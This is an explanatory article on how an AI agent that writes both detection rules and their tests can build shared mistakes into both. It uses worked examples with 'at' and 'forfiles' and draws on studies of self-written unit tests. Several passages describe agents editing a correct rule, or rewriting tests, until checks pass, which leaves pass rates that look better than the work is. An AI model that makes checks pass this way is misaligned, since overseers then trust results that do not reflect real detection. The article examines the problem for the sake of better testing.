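# Independence of testing when one AI agent writes detection rules and their tests

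## Detection rules, their tests, and the agents that write both

A detection rule is a query or pattern that raises an alert when it matches events in telemetry, the logs and event records that computers, networks and cloud services produce as they run. Security teams depend on these rules because a large organisation produces too much telemetry for people to read.

Until recently, people wrote both the rules and their tests. Now much of this work is done by agents, which are language models that can call software tools and work through a task in many steps. Often the same agent writes a rule and its test. If that agent has misunderstood the attack, the misunderstanding can enter both, and the test will pass.

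### One rule, line by line

Linux has a command named `at`, which runs another command once, at a later time. Administrators use it to restart a service at night. Intruders use it to run their own code after they have logged off. A short rule against the intruders might look like this:

```
log source:  process-creation events from Linux machines
fields:      program, command_line, account
condition:   program ends with "/at"
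             AND command_line contains "at -f"
             AND NOT account is "backup"
alert:       medium severity, "at job scheduled from a script file"
```

The log source determines which telemetry the rule runs over, here the record that a monitoring tool writes each time a machine starts a program. Fields are the named slots in that record. The condition combines tests on the fields. The program must be `at`, and the option `-f`, which makes `at` read its job from a file, must be present. The third line of the condition excludes an account that schedules a legitimate job every night. When an event satisfies the whole condition, an analyst receives an alert.

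The example is a simplified version of a rule that the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, with an exclusion added. The original comes from a run published in *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that turn threat reports into detection rules. It is written in Sigma, an open format that software can convert into the query languages of different log platforms. The public library SigmaHQ holds more than 3,000 Sigma rules.

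A well-formed rule can still use the wrong log source, name a field that the local telemetry lacks, or match far too many events. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) found that several general-purpose models produced valid Sigma files with weak detection logic.

### True alerts, false alerts and misses

Suppose that over a year intruders use `at` 50 times on a network. In 30 cases they schedule a script file. In the other 20 they pipe the command in, as in `echo 'command' | at now + 3 minutes`, which involves no `-f`. Administrators, meanwhile, schedule 10 harmless script files from ordinary accounts. The rule above then gives these results:

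| | Rule raises an alert | Rule stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 30 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Harmless activity | 10 false positives | all remaining events |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct (true positives divided by all alerts), here 30/40 = 75%. Recall is the share of attacks that the rule catches (true positives divided by all attacks), here 30/50 = 60%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.67 here. In *RulePilot*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used these measures to score agent-written rules on 229,968 log records that included 61 simulated attacks.

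The script file and the pipe are two procedures, or concrete ways of carrying out the same attack technique. Most techniques have several procedures, and a rule that covers one may miss the rest.

False positives are also easier to notice than false negatives, because they land in an analyst's queue, where someone will eventually complain. A false negative adds nothing to the queue, so a team can measure recall only if it knows about the attacks from another source. In the extreme case, a rule never fires. According to the documentation of the security platform Wazuh, some rules appear active but never match because they query a field that does not exist. Wazuh's engine rejects such rules when it checks them. Without a check of that kind, a team cannot tell from the absence of alerts whether a rule is broken or there was nothing to detect.

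### What a test consists of

A test of a rule has an input event, an expected result, and a reason to believe the expected result is right. The first two are easy to write down. For example, Panther's *Testing* describes a test on its log-analysis platform as a sample event plus a true-or-false value for whether the rule should raise an alert.

For the `at` rule, a positive test (one that must produce an alert) could contain the command line `at -f /tmp/job.sh now + 3 minutes`, run from a web server's account. A benign test (one that must not produce an alert) could contain the same command run from the backup account. Panther recommends at least one test of each kind. LimaCharlie's *Unit Tests* describes a similar arrangement on another platform, where a rule includes one list of events that should match and another of events that should not. The platform reports an error if a new or edited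 rule fails on either list.

Software testers use the term test oracle for whatever determines the correct result of a test. For a detection rule, the oracle determines whether an event should raise an alert. It may be a log kept from running the attack, an analyst's label on the event, or only the rule author's belief about what attacks look like. Panther's test file has a field for the expected result but none for the grounds behind it, so a pass looks the same in all three cases.

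Glenford Myers, in the 1979 textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, insisted that testers define the expected output in advance. According to the extract reproduced in O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*, a tester who doesn't will probably accept a plausible but wrong output because of "the eye seeing what it wants to see". Writing the expected result down first prevents this, but it doesn't help if that result was wrong from the start.

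Input events come from four main sources:

- A synthetic event is a log record that a model or script writes, with no real activity behind it; Microsoft's *Accelerating detection engineering using AI assisted synthetic attack logs generation* (2026) describes agents that write such records from a description of an attacker's action.
- Emulation means carrying out an attacker's action safely on a real system so that it produces real telemetry, a method that Microsoft considers accurate but slow and laborious.
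- A recorded attack is telemetry that a team has kept from an earlier emulation or intrusion and can replay against new rules, as the automated tool in Splunk's *CI/CD Detection Engineering* does.
- Production logs are an organisation's own everyday records, and Elastic's *Validate and test rules* advises previewing a new rule on a stretch of them, for example 7 to 14 days, before enabling it.

### From threat report to finished rule

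*AVDA* (Bulut, DePaolis and colleagues, 2026) lists the traditional steps in writing a detection rule: find a gap in protection, draft the detection logic, run unit tests (small tests of the rule by itself), and validate the rule on real data. The work usually starts with prose. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical passage, from a report by the security company Mandiant on the hacking group APT41. According to the passage, the group attacked Citrix network devices from a particular internet address in January 2020 and ran the command `file /bin/pwd`, perhaps to confirm that a device was vulnerable.

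A rule that matches the address is easy to write but stops working once the group changes address. A rule that matches the command should last longer, but its author has to know whether the devices log commands, which field holds them, and how often administrators run the same command for ordinary reasons. The passage includes none of this information, so the author fills the gaps from general knowledge, from the local telemetry or by guessing.

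An agent goes through much the same steps. In the run Chakraborty and colleagues published, the task was to detect shell commands piped to `at`. The agent first looked up the technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, and listed the available log tables. Next it retrieved threat reports, searched for existing Sigma rules and inspected the columns of the process-creation table. It then ran a series of queries on the telemetry and found three variants of the attack: piping commands to `at`, passing it a script file, and starting it through the helper program `env`. The final query returned 10 events. The agent checked that its output had the right format and submitted a Sigma rule and the query.

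To the agent, this looked like success because the query ran and returned events of the expected kind. But the benchmark had a separate oracle. Its builders had carried out the attacks on real machines and recorded, for each task, the patterns that a true attack event matches. The query's F1 score against those patterns was 0.35, probably in part because one of its clauses matched every launch of `at`, whatever the arguments. This is a single run of an early-2026 model, and the agent was exploring data rather than writing formal tests, but it shows that a query can return plausible events and still identify the attack poorly.

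The benchmark's task ends with the rule, but systems in commercial use also generate tests. *Agentic detection engineering*, from the security company mnemonic, describes an agent that reads each incoming report, lists the behaviours worth detecting and compares them with the company's existing rules. When a behaviour needs a new rule, a coordinating workflow passes the work to a set of "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and checks. One skill selects the events, another checks the finished rule for errors, and a separate one generates tests. An analyst reviews the draft before anyone deploys it.

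Goose (2025) describes how the payments company Block's own agent creates, tests and edits rule content. The agent in Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* likewise generates both synthetic events and draft rules from a threat report.

Agents are appealing because they draft rules quickly, and the drafts are good in some respects. Bulut and colleagues had 11 models in various configurations recreate 92 rules already in production, which gave 5,796 generated rules. Of these, 99.4% addressed the right attack technique and 95.9% had valid syntax, but only 8.9% matched the exclusions in the human-written originals. The low match rate is unsurprising because an exclusion, such as the one for the backup account, records what is normal on one particular network, and a threat report cannot supply that information. A good benign test depends on the same local knowledge, so an agent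 without information about the nightly backup job will leave out the exclusion and has no basis for writing the test that would expose the omission.

### Why authors were not supposed to test their own work

Long before language models, Myers advised programmers to avoid testing their own programs. Purdue University's *The Art of Software Testing*, a set of teaching notes on Myers's book, gives two reasons. Programmers know what their code should do, so they may fail to notice when it does something else. They also do not really want to find errors in it.

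The Register's *Rules of Thumb (sometimes) considered harmful* (2005) gives a different reason. If programmers misunderstand the specification, or the business that the program serves, their tests may contain the same error as their code. Even a diligent author who wants to find every fault would then test against the wrong idea of what the program should do.

The same article also defends programmers who test their own work. If they hand over untested programs, the testing team spends its time on silly mistakes and may run out before reaching the complicated ones. The training material of the ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, takes a similar middle position. As reproduced in *Independent Testing*, it attributes the value of an independent tester to the different cognitive biases of author and tester, but adds that independence does not replace familiarity, and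 that developers can efficiently find many defects in their own code. The two positions are broadly compatible, because programmers are well placed to catch code that departs from what they meant but badly placed to catch errors in what they meant.

This evidence comes from people who write software, and it only partly applies to agents that write detection rules. It is unclear whether a language model has anything like a programmer's reluctance to find fault with their own work. The argument from misunderstanding transfers more easily, because it requires only that the rule and the test rest on the same reading of the same report. No published experiment appears to compare the tests an agent writes for its own detection rules with tests from an independent source, so it is not known how often this happens or how much harm it does.

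A test is independent of a rule to the degree that a mistake in the rule does not make the same mistake in the test more likely. If one person writes the rule and another writes the test, they are still not fully independent if both read the same misleading report. An agent that checks its own rule against an attack recorded elsewhere has some independence. Independence is lowest when a single agent reads the report, writes the rule, invents the test event and decides what the right answer is. What a pass shows in that case needs explaining.

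## How one agent's rule and test come to share a mistake

A shared mistake is a false assumption that both a rule and its test depend on, so the test cannot reveal it. An agent can make one without cheating or being especially careless. Five ordinary ways of working lead to shared mistakes, and one short rule can illustrate all five.

### A rule that passes its test and never fires

The Windows utility `forfiles` runs a command once for each file that matches a description. An administrator might use it to delete old logs, but an intruder can use it to start another program indirectly. In a public attack test listed in *Find sigma rule*, `forfiles` searches a system folder for `notepad.exe` and opens the calculator, a stand-in for malware, for each copy it finds. Rauch and Anhaus (2022) note in *Forfiles Command Execution* that this trick can get around controls that allow only approved programs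 to run.

Suppose an agent reads a report of such an attack and writes this rule:

```
log source:  process-creation events from Windows machines
condition:   Image equals "forfiles.exe"
             AND CommandLine contains "/c"
alert:       medium severity, "command run through forfiles"
```

The `Image` field identifies the program, and the option `/c` introduces the command that `forfiles` will run. For the test, the agent writes a synthetic event:

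```
Image:        forfiles.exe
CommandLine:  forfiles /p c:\windows\system32 /m notepad.exe /c calc.exe
expected:     alert
```

The event satisfies both parts of the condition, so the test passes, but the rule never fires on a real machine. In logs from the Windows monitoring tool Sysmon, `Image` holds the program's full path, according to *process creation*. The real value would be something like `C:\Windows\System32\forfiles.exe`, which does not equal `forfiles.exe`. Checking for the same value in the `NewProcessName` field of Windows' own process-creation record would also fail, because that field holds the full path too, according to LogRhythm's *V 2.0 : Process Creation/Termination Events*.

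The example is invented, but the mistake is easy to make because the bare name is correct in other places. Elastic's *Command Execution via ForFiles* (2025) compares a field named `process.name` with `forfiles.exe`, which is right for Elastic's log format. Sysmon has a second field, `OriginalFileName`, for the name stored inside the program file. The rule by Rauch and Anhaus accepts either an `Image` that ends with `\forfiles.exe` or an `OriginalFileName` of `forfiles.exe`. An agent that has seen all these rules can pair the bare name with the wrong field. When Microsoft scored synthetic logs against real ones, it counted a bare `forfiles.exe` as a match for the full path. That is reasonable for judging whether a log describes the right action, but a rule that requires equality treats the two as different.

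### Five routes to the same mistake

The agent may make the mistake before it writes either the rule or the test. For example, it might read in a threat report that the attackers "ran forfiles.exe" and note the process name as `forfiles.exe`. It then puts that value into the rule's condition and later into the test event. The rule and the test seem separate because the agent need not look at the rule while it writes the test, but both depend on the same misread source. Starting a fresh session for the test would not help if the new session received the same note.

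An agent can also carry a mistake over more directly, by writing the test from the rule. It goes through the finished condition line by line and fills in an event that satisfies each part. This produces a circular test, which restates the rule's condition and so passes whether or not the rule catches the attack. Scanner's *Detection Engineering*, a guide to using AI assistants on the company's log platform, recommends a similar order of work, in which the assistant writes a rule and is later prompted for unit tests, with the rule's logic repeated in the prompt.

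People worked this way before they had agents. Magonia's *a five year retrospective on detection as code* describes a typical process in which analysts receive threat intelligence, write a rule, and then create a test to match the intended logic. Magonia explains that analysts often have no safe way to carry out the activity they want to detect, so they write what they think an event will include.

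The rule and test can still share a mistake if the agent writes the test first. Magonia recommends "test-driven detection", after the software practice of writing tests first, and this works well if the test event comes from a real attack. If the agent invents the event, its mistakes in the event carry over to the rule. For example, an agent that put a bare `forfiles.exe` in the event copies that value into the rule when it checks the event to see what to match. It may also copy incidental details it made up, such as an account name, which make the rule narrower without making the test harder to pass.

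An agent that starts with a correct rule can still introduce the mistake while fixing a failed test. Agents that can run tests usually rerun them and make edits until they pass. But a failed test shows only that the rule and the test don't match, not which one is wrong. Suppose the agent correctly requires `Image` to end with `\forfiles.exe` but writes the bare name into the test event. The test fails because the event contains no backslash. The agent can put the full path into the event, or it can change the rule to accept only the bare name. Either edit makes the test pass, but the second breaks a correct rule.

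Scanner's guide contains a disagreement of this kind, apparently by accident. Its example rule is meant to flag a user of Amazon's cloud who repeatedly fails to change access policies. The first version counts failures separately for each user and type of action, and it needs three failures of one type to raise an alert. The guide's positive test has one user fail twice at one type of action and once at another. The highest count is two, so the rule would not raise an alert and the test would fail.

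An agent could repair this by changing the rule to count all of a user's failures together, or by rewriting the test so that all three failures are of the same type. The guide's prompts support both repairs. One is a request for users with three or more failures, while a later one describes the attack as repeated failures of the same type by the same user. The choice depends on how attackers behave, and neither the rule nor the test contains that information. Scanner also advises running rules on recent real logs. This adds outside evidence, but mostly about how often a rule fires on ordinary activity.

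Repair loops are useful when the agent has a fixed standard to meet. *Automated Detection Engineering* (2026), the security company Mitiga's account of its own system of agents, reports that repairing rejected rules instead of discarding them gave the largest single improvement in quality. The repair step rewrites the rule to meet a written rulebook, and the rule must then fire on real customer telemetry within set noise limits. Mitiga added the telemetry check because a rule can look perfect and still depend on events that do not exist in real data.

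The remaining way a rule and its test can share a mistake is by omission. `forfiles` accepts its option as `/c` or `-c`, and the rules by Elastic and by Rauch and Anhaus cover both spellings, but the example rule covers only `/c`. An agent that does not know about `-c` will leave it out of the rule and has no reason to test for it. There are also more elaborate variants. In one attack description that Microsoft used, intruders disguise parts of a `forfiles` command with hexadecimal characters.

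An agent can overlook benign look-alikes in the same way, like the nightly backup job in the `at` example. Elastic's current rule ignores several housekeeping commands, such as those that copy or delete each file found, and anything that Windows' own system account runs. An earlier version had none of these exclusions, and Elastic presumably added them after seeing false alerts. If an agent leaves such cases out of both the rule and the tests, every test may be accurate, but the suite will still pass a rule that floods analysts with alerts about file clean-ups.

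### Why a higher pass rate can be bad news

The calculation below uses hypothetical numbers to show how shared mistakes affect test results. No one appears to have measured the real values for detection rules, and the closest measurements come from agents that test their own program code.

Let p be the probability that a rule rests on a certain false assumption, q the probability that its test does, and r the correlation between the two. The probability that both rest on it is then

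```
P(both) = pq + r × √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) )
```

The term pq is the probability that the rule and test would share the mistake if they were independent. The rest is the excess that comes from their common origin. With p = q = 0.2, the square root is 0.16, so the rule and test share the mistake in 4% of cases if r = 0 and in 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6% of cases if r = 0.6. At r = 0.6, a faulty rule has a test with the same fault 68% of the time, compared with 20% under independence.

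Assume that a rule passes when rule and test are both right or both share the mistake, and fails when only one of them is wrong. For 1,000 rules this gives:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (pass) | 640 | 736 | 800 |
| Both share the mistake (pass) | 40 | 136 | 200 |
| Only the rule is wrong (fail) | 160 | 64 | 0 |
| Only the test is wrong (fail) | 160 | 64 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 68% | 87% | 100% |
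| Faulty share of passed rules | 5.9% | 15.6% | 20% |

In every column the agent writes 200 faulty rules. As the correlation rises, more rules pass, and more of those that pass are faulty. A team that chose between two agents by pass rate would pick the one at 87% over the one at 68%, and would put more than three times as many faulty rules into production as it would have with the other. With perfect correlation every rule passes, including all 200 faulty ones.

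A high pass rate can also mean that the agent rarely makes the mistake. If an agent made it in only 7% of rules and 7% of tests, independently, about 87% of its rules would also pass, but only 0.6% of those would be faulty. The pass rate alone is not enough to distinguish this agent from the one whose errors are correlated, so someone has to check a sample of the passed rules against evidence from another source.

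A repair loop removes even the limited filtering in the table. Suppose the agent resolves every disagreement by picking either the rule or the test at random and editing it to match the other. Half of the repairs end with both right and half with both wrong. In the independent case, the 320 failures become 160 sound rules and 160 faulty ones, which brings the totals to 800 sound and 200 faulty. All 1,000 pass, and the faulty share is back at 20%. If the agent instead always trusts the test and edits only the rule, the final share of faulty rules equals q, the test's own error rate. That loop improves the rules only if the tests are more reliable than the original rules.

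This simple model covers one possible mistake at a time, and in it a correct test always exposes a faulty rule. Real tests often miss faults even when they don't share them, so the proportion of passed rules that are faulty could be higher than calculated here.

### A commercial case: Google's Detection Engineering Agent

In Google's Detection Engineering Agent, part of the Google Security Operations platform, test events and rules come from the same source. *Building Towards an Agentic SOC*, by a Google employee (mhm, 2025), introduced customers to its forerunner, a pilot. A user entered a sign of an attack, such as a command-line argument, and the pilot generated events for different ways the threat could appear, then ran existing rules over them. *Introducing the Emerging Threats Center in Google Security Operations* (Corde and Karpinski, 2025) described a fuller system that also drafts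 new rules.

The agent first turns a threat report into a "Threat Detection Opportunity". This is a structured record with a one-sentence summary, the attack technique, supporting passages from the report, the relevant log types, and lists of files, processes, addresses and similar details. Everything else follows from it:

```
threat report
  └─ Threat Detection Opportunity
       ├─ synthetic events, which the agent runs existing rules over
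       └─ draft rule, if no existing rule matches the events
```

According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, a manual for the tools an AI application can call on the platform, the record provides all the information needed to generate synthetic logs and to create a new rule. As documented, the rule-drafting tool takes no other description of the threat. A misreading in the record can therefore end up in both the synthetic logs and the rule.

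Google Cloud warns that a language model produces the record from user-supplied text and that customers should treat the record as untrusted. It calls for strict validation or human review before anyone uses the record to write rules. The warning is about malicious text that could create blind spots, but an accidental misreading would spread in the same way.

A hypothetical case shows how the `forfiles` mistake might move through such a system. A customer already has a rule that correctly looks for the full path, but the record leads to synthetic events with the bare name. The existing rule does not match them, so the agent reports a gap in coverage and drafts a rule that looks for the bare name. If someone runs the events again, the new rule matches and the gap appears closed. However, the customer's original rule already worked, and the new one never fires on real events. Google's process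 has some protection against malformed events because it tests the parsing of raw logs while it generates them, but a parser would probably accept a bare name as readily as a path.

Google makes both modest and ambitious claims for the test. Jon Ramsey, a vice-president at Google Cloud, told Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps*, that the synthetic logs play through the system to "validate that those rules are active". The test can support that claim, because a rule that fires on an injected event must be installed, running and able to produce a detection. Google Cloud's manual goes further and presents the coverage check as a way to "prove coverage". The check could do that only if the injected events closely resembled real attacks. Corde and Karpinski write that the events accurately mimic attackers' behaviour, but give no measurement.

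Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* describes the framework that delivers the events to the rules. The framework injects the events in the platform's common log format and labels them so that the resulting alerts stay out of analysts' queues. Google Cloud describes the Threat Detection Opportunity as "acting as a unit test". The agent also drafts the rule from this record, so the same record serves as both the source of the rule and the test oracle.

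Two samples from Google's documentation show that a rule can match an event that lacks the behavior the rule is meant to detect. A rule in Google Cloud's tool manual is meant to detect encoded commands in PowerShell, the Windows scripting language. It searches for the options `-e`, `-enc` or `-encodedcommand`, regardless of capitalization. An event in Google Cloud's simulation guide runs PowerShell with `-ExecutionPolicy`, an option administrators often use. The rule would match this event because the option begins with `-E`, although the event contains no encoded command. A coverage check would list this as a match. Neither sample is the agent's output, but an agent could make the same mistake, and a list of matching rules would not reveal it.

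The coverage check is more informative when the rules and the test events come from different sources. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) describes an audit of Google's existing rules against a recent attack that spread through the software package Axios. On synthetic events, the rules caught the middle stages of the attack but missed the installation script at the start and the connection to the attackers' server at the end. Those rules were not based on the same record as the events, so a match is unlikely to come from a shared misreading. A miss is harder to interpret, since it could reflect a real gap or an unrealistic event. The team then wrote rules for the missed stages, but the article reports no test of these rules on real attack telemetry.

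Google's documentation requires a person to approve new rules. Under an earlier version, users reviewed the text of a draft and then created the rule by hand. Under the current version, the AI application asks the user to approve or reject each draft and installs the approved ones. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* also recommends two checks before a rule goes into production. One tool verifies that the rule has valid syntax and compiles, and another runs the rule on historical data. Only the historical run tests a rule on events that did not come from the agent.

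It is less clear whether the agent tests a new draft at all. Ramsey and Chakravarty write that it validates new rules with synthetic events. According to the tool manual, this is possible if the request includes events, but the request format printed there has no field for them. In Kortix's *detection engineering coverage evaluation*, a marketplace copy of the instructions that Google publishes for the agent, the agent drafts rules in the sixth of seven steps and summarises its findings in the seventh. No step runs the events over the new drafts, though the drafting tool may do so internally. Google does not document whether one model produces the record, the events and the rules, or how often the record misstates the report.

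### Can an AI program catch its own bad rules?

Some practitioners have started to write standards for this kind of automation. The *Detection Engineering AI Maturity Framework* grades a security team's use of AI on four levels, from "none" to "autonomous", across ten areas. At the top level, according to the framework's page on *Detection Authoring*, agents draft and test rules, then submit them to people, who approve the rules but do not write them.

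The page on *Detection Testing & Validation* lists "test-as-rule-restatement" as an anti-pattern, a common practice that does harm. The term refers to an AI-generated test that is circular because it repeats the rule's condition in a different form. The page also lists testing only on synthetic telemetry as an anti-pattern. Yet according to the same page, a team can safely automate AI-written rules only if the same AI program can produce "tests that catch its own bad outputs".

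These positions are compatible if "program" means a team's whole use of AI, as it seems to elsewhere on the page. Such a program could have separate agents for rules and tests, and could use outside data. At the page's top level, agents should estimate false positives on the full historical telemetry and generate scenarios for emulation. But that level does not require the tester to be separate from the author, so a team could apparently reach it with one agent in both roles.

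Emulation would catch the `forfiles` mistake, because running the tool once on a test machine produces an event with the full path. The false-positive estimate could make matters worse, because a rule that never fires produces no false alerts on any historical data and would get a perfect score. An engineer who knew that administrators run `forfiles` every week might find that score suspicious, but an automatic gate (a check that a rule must pass before it moves on) that rejects rules only for producing too many alerts would let the broken rule through.

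### What circular tests are still good for

Circular tests can catch mistakes in how the agent implements its intention, though they cannot show that the intention itself is wrong. If the agent leaves out a bracket, or writes OR where it meant AND, a test that restates the intended condition will often fail. In the disagreement in Scanner's guide, for example, a test written after the rule would have exposed a problem with how the rule counted.

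These tests can also catch some wrong field names. If the rule contains a misspelt `Imge` and the event has `Image`, the test fails. If the agent believes the field is named `ProcessPath` and uses that name in both, the test passes unless something else checks the name. A platform that accepts only events in its own format provides such a check. This is one advantage of Google's simulation, where events have to fit the common log format. The format determines which fields exist and what type of value they hold, but it would not normally require a text field to contain a full path.

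The most lasting use of a circular test is catching regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. Rules change often as teams add exclusions and rename fields, and Google Cloud lists regression testing among the main uses of event simulation. If an engineer adds an exclusion that accidentally disables a rule, even a circular test written before the change will fail.

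Regression tests preserve mistakes as well as working behaviour. Suppose an engineer discovers the `forfiles` problem and changes the condition to require a path ending in `\forfiles.exe`. The old synthetic event still has the bare name, so the corrected rule fails the test that the broken rule passed. An engineer who understands the problem will replace the event, but an agent told to make all tests pass may restore the broken rule.

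## What self-generated unit tests show in AI coding

Researchers have measured shared mistakes in program code, where agents routinely write a program and then its unit tests. A unit test runs a small part of the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value, which serves as the test oracle. None of the experiments involved detection rules, so the results apply to rules only as far as rules resemble programs.

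### Testing code that is already wrong

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It measured how well five language models test programs known to be faulty. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. The programming tasks came from three public benchmarks: HumanEval+ (164 short Python problems), MBPP (974 introductory ones) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that use 139 software libraries). Each task has a description in ordinary language, a correct reference program and a set of reference tests.

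To collect faulty programs, the researchers had each model write ten solutions per task and ran them against the reference tests. They kept programs that gave wrong answers, but discarded any that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. From the rest, they kept at most one program per task, the one that failed the fewest tests. This left plausible programs with faults that are fairly hard to notice. The faults were also ones that models make themselves, unlike seeded faults, which a researcher adds on purpose.

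The study separates triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the reference program. It detects the fault only if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference program, which requires a correct expected value. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but a faulty version returns 0 when every number is negative:

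| Input | Correct output | Faulty output | Test expects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Not triggered |
| −3, −7 | −3 | 0 | 0 | Triggered but not detected |
| −3, −7 | −3 | 0 | −3 | Detected |

The middle row describes a mistake shared by the program and its test. The input triggers the fault, but the test's expected output is the same wrong answer, so the faulty program passes.

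Konstantinou and colleagues compared three main workflows:

- The model saw only the task description, in a fresh session.
- The model saw the faulty program in a fresh session, with or without the description.
- The model received the task, gave the faulty program as its answer, and then wrote tests in the same conversation, as a coding agent normally would.

In the same-session workflow, the researchers inserted a stored faulty program as the model's answer, so that all the workflows had the same faults to detect. The models could repair tests that did not compile, but the repair loop did not edit tests to make them pass.

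Tests from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests that the models wrote after the faulty code. The gap is 11 percentage points, or a relative fall of 44%. The paper prints the gaps for individual models with a percent sign, but they make sense only as percentage points, because most of them lie between 8 and 18 and could not average out to a relative fall of 44%. The table shows how many points each alternative fell behind tests from the description alone:

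| Model | Description plus code | Summary of code | Chain of thought | Self-verification | Same session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Mean | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

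The last row gives simple means of the rows above. The paper's own averages are slightly lower in two columns, at 13.4 for chain of thought and 11.7 for the same session. Every gap in the table is statistically significant.

Writing tests in a fresh session helped only when the model couldn't see the faulty code. The tests in the "description plus code" column also came from fresh sessions, but they did about as badly as tests from the original conversation. Seeing the code therefore seems to matter more than having just written it. Tests written from the code alone were only 1.9 points worse than tests written from both the description and the code.

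But the same model did much better when it worked from the description alone, so a team can gain some independence without a second model by controlling what the tester reads. Whether a different model would add more depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

Instructions to think harder did not have this effect. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests. Chain of verification, a self-verification method, has the model draft tests, answer questions meant to expose mistakes in them, and then revise the draft. Both methods did much worse than giving the model the description alone. They still included the faulty program, and even careful reasoning from a wrong program can lead to a wrong expected value.

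Having the model summarize the code in ordinary language before writing the tests did worst on average. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of 95 sources, that a summary generated from buggy code is still derived from that code, even if the next model sees only the summary. The summary looks like a specification, but it may describe what the program does instead of what it should do.

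Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, showed almost none of this. Depending on the model, it averaged between 95.7% and 99.2% for tests from the description alone, and between 95.2% and 98.8% for tests from the same session. A team that accepted tests based on coverage would have had no reason to prefer either set.

The number of tests did not explain the gap either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Tests written from the description also often triggered fewer faults than the other tests but detected more. Models that had seen the faulty code probably chose inputs that triggered the faults, then accepted the faulty outputs as correct. Konstantinou and colleagues present this explanation as probable because they did not assess the expected values directly.

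Most faults went undetected under every workflow. For 1,000 faulty programs like these, tests written in the same session as the code would detect about 140 faults, and tests written from the description alone would detect about 250. Undetected faults would fall from 860 to 750, or by about an eighth. Some of the 750 presumably remain because the model misreads the description the same way when writing the code and the tests, and others because no test uses an input that exposes the fault. The overall rates do not separate these causes.

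The rates would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of faults, because the researchers chose ones that were hard to expose. But the results also overstate how well the tests would work in practice, because a detection counts only if the test passes on the reference program, which a developer does not have. Without that program, some tests fail because they are wrong, and someone has to sort those failures from the real ones.

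The five models are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably write fewer faulty programs, but the study cannot show whether they rely less on faulty code when they test it. Reasoning alone did not eliminate the same-session gap, which was 13.6 points for GPT-5 mini with its reasoning mode on and 13.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash with it off.

### More test files, similar numbers of solved issues

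If tests from the same session are weak, an agent that writes many of them should gain little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines this on more realistic tasks. It analyses 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (problem reports) from open-source Python projects. In each run, an agent edits a project's code to solve an issue, and the benchmark's own tests check the result.

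The agents ran commands through a simple tool. Its standard prompt recommended testing edge cases but let the model decide whether to write tests. Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt for four of the models. They asked two that had room to write more tests to add at least one new test file, and told two that often wrote tests not to create any.

| Model | Runs with a new test file | Issues solved | Change under the new prompt |
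|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | Not tried |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 13 fewer of 500 (tests discouraged) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 9 fewer of 500 (tests discouraged) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | Not tried |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 5 fewer of 500 (tests encouraged) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | No change (tests encouraged) |

The new prompts changed behaviour considerably. GPT-5.2, for example, started writing test files on 93.2% of the issues. It solved 359 issues under each prompt, but with the new prompt it solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. None of the four changes in the number of solved issues was statistically significant. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) when told not to create test files.

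This does not show that the tests were worthless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a meaningful loss is possible. Chen and colleagues say that their comparisons do not establish equal effectiveness. They ran each issue once per prompt, and some of the original runs used different software versions or a different route to the model.

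The result is also consistent with that of Konstantinou and colleagues, who measured whether tests detect that a given program is wrong, while Chen and colleagues measured whether the agent's final program is right. A test improves the final program only if it exposes a fault and the agent then repairs it correctly. If tests that agents write after their code detect only a small share of the harder faults, adding or removing them should change few outcomes.

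The small changes have other possible explanations. Agents told not to create test files could still run the project's existing human-written tests and check small pieces of code directly. Many of the new files were also closer to notes than to tests. Across the five models that wrote enough files to analyse, the files contained 44,196 statements that printed a value and 8,796 that checked a condition. A print statement doesn't record an expected result, so the agent has to judge the printed value from its own understanding of the task.

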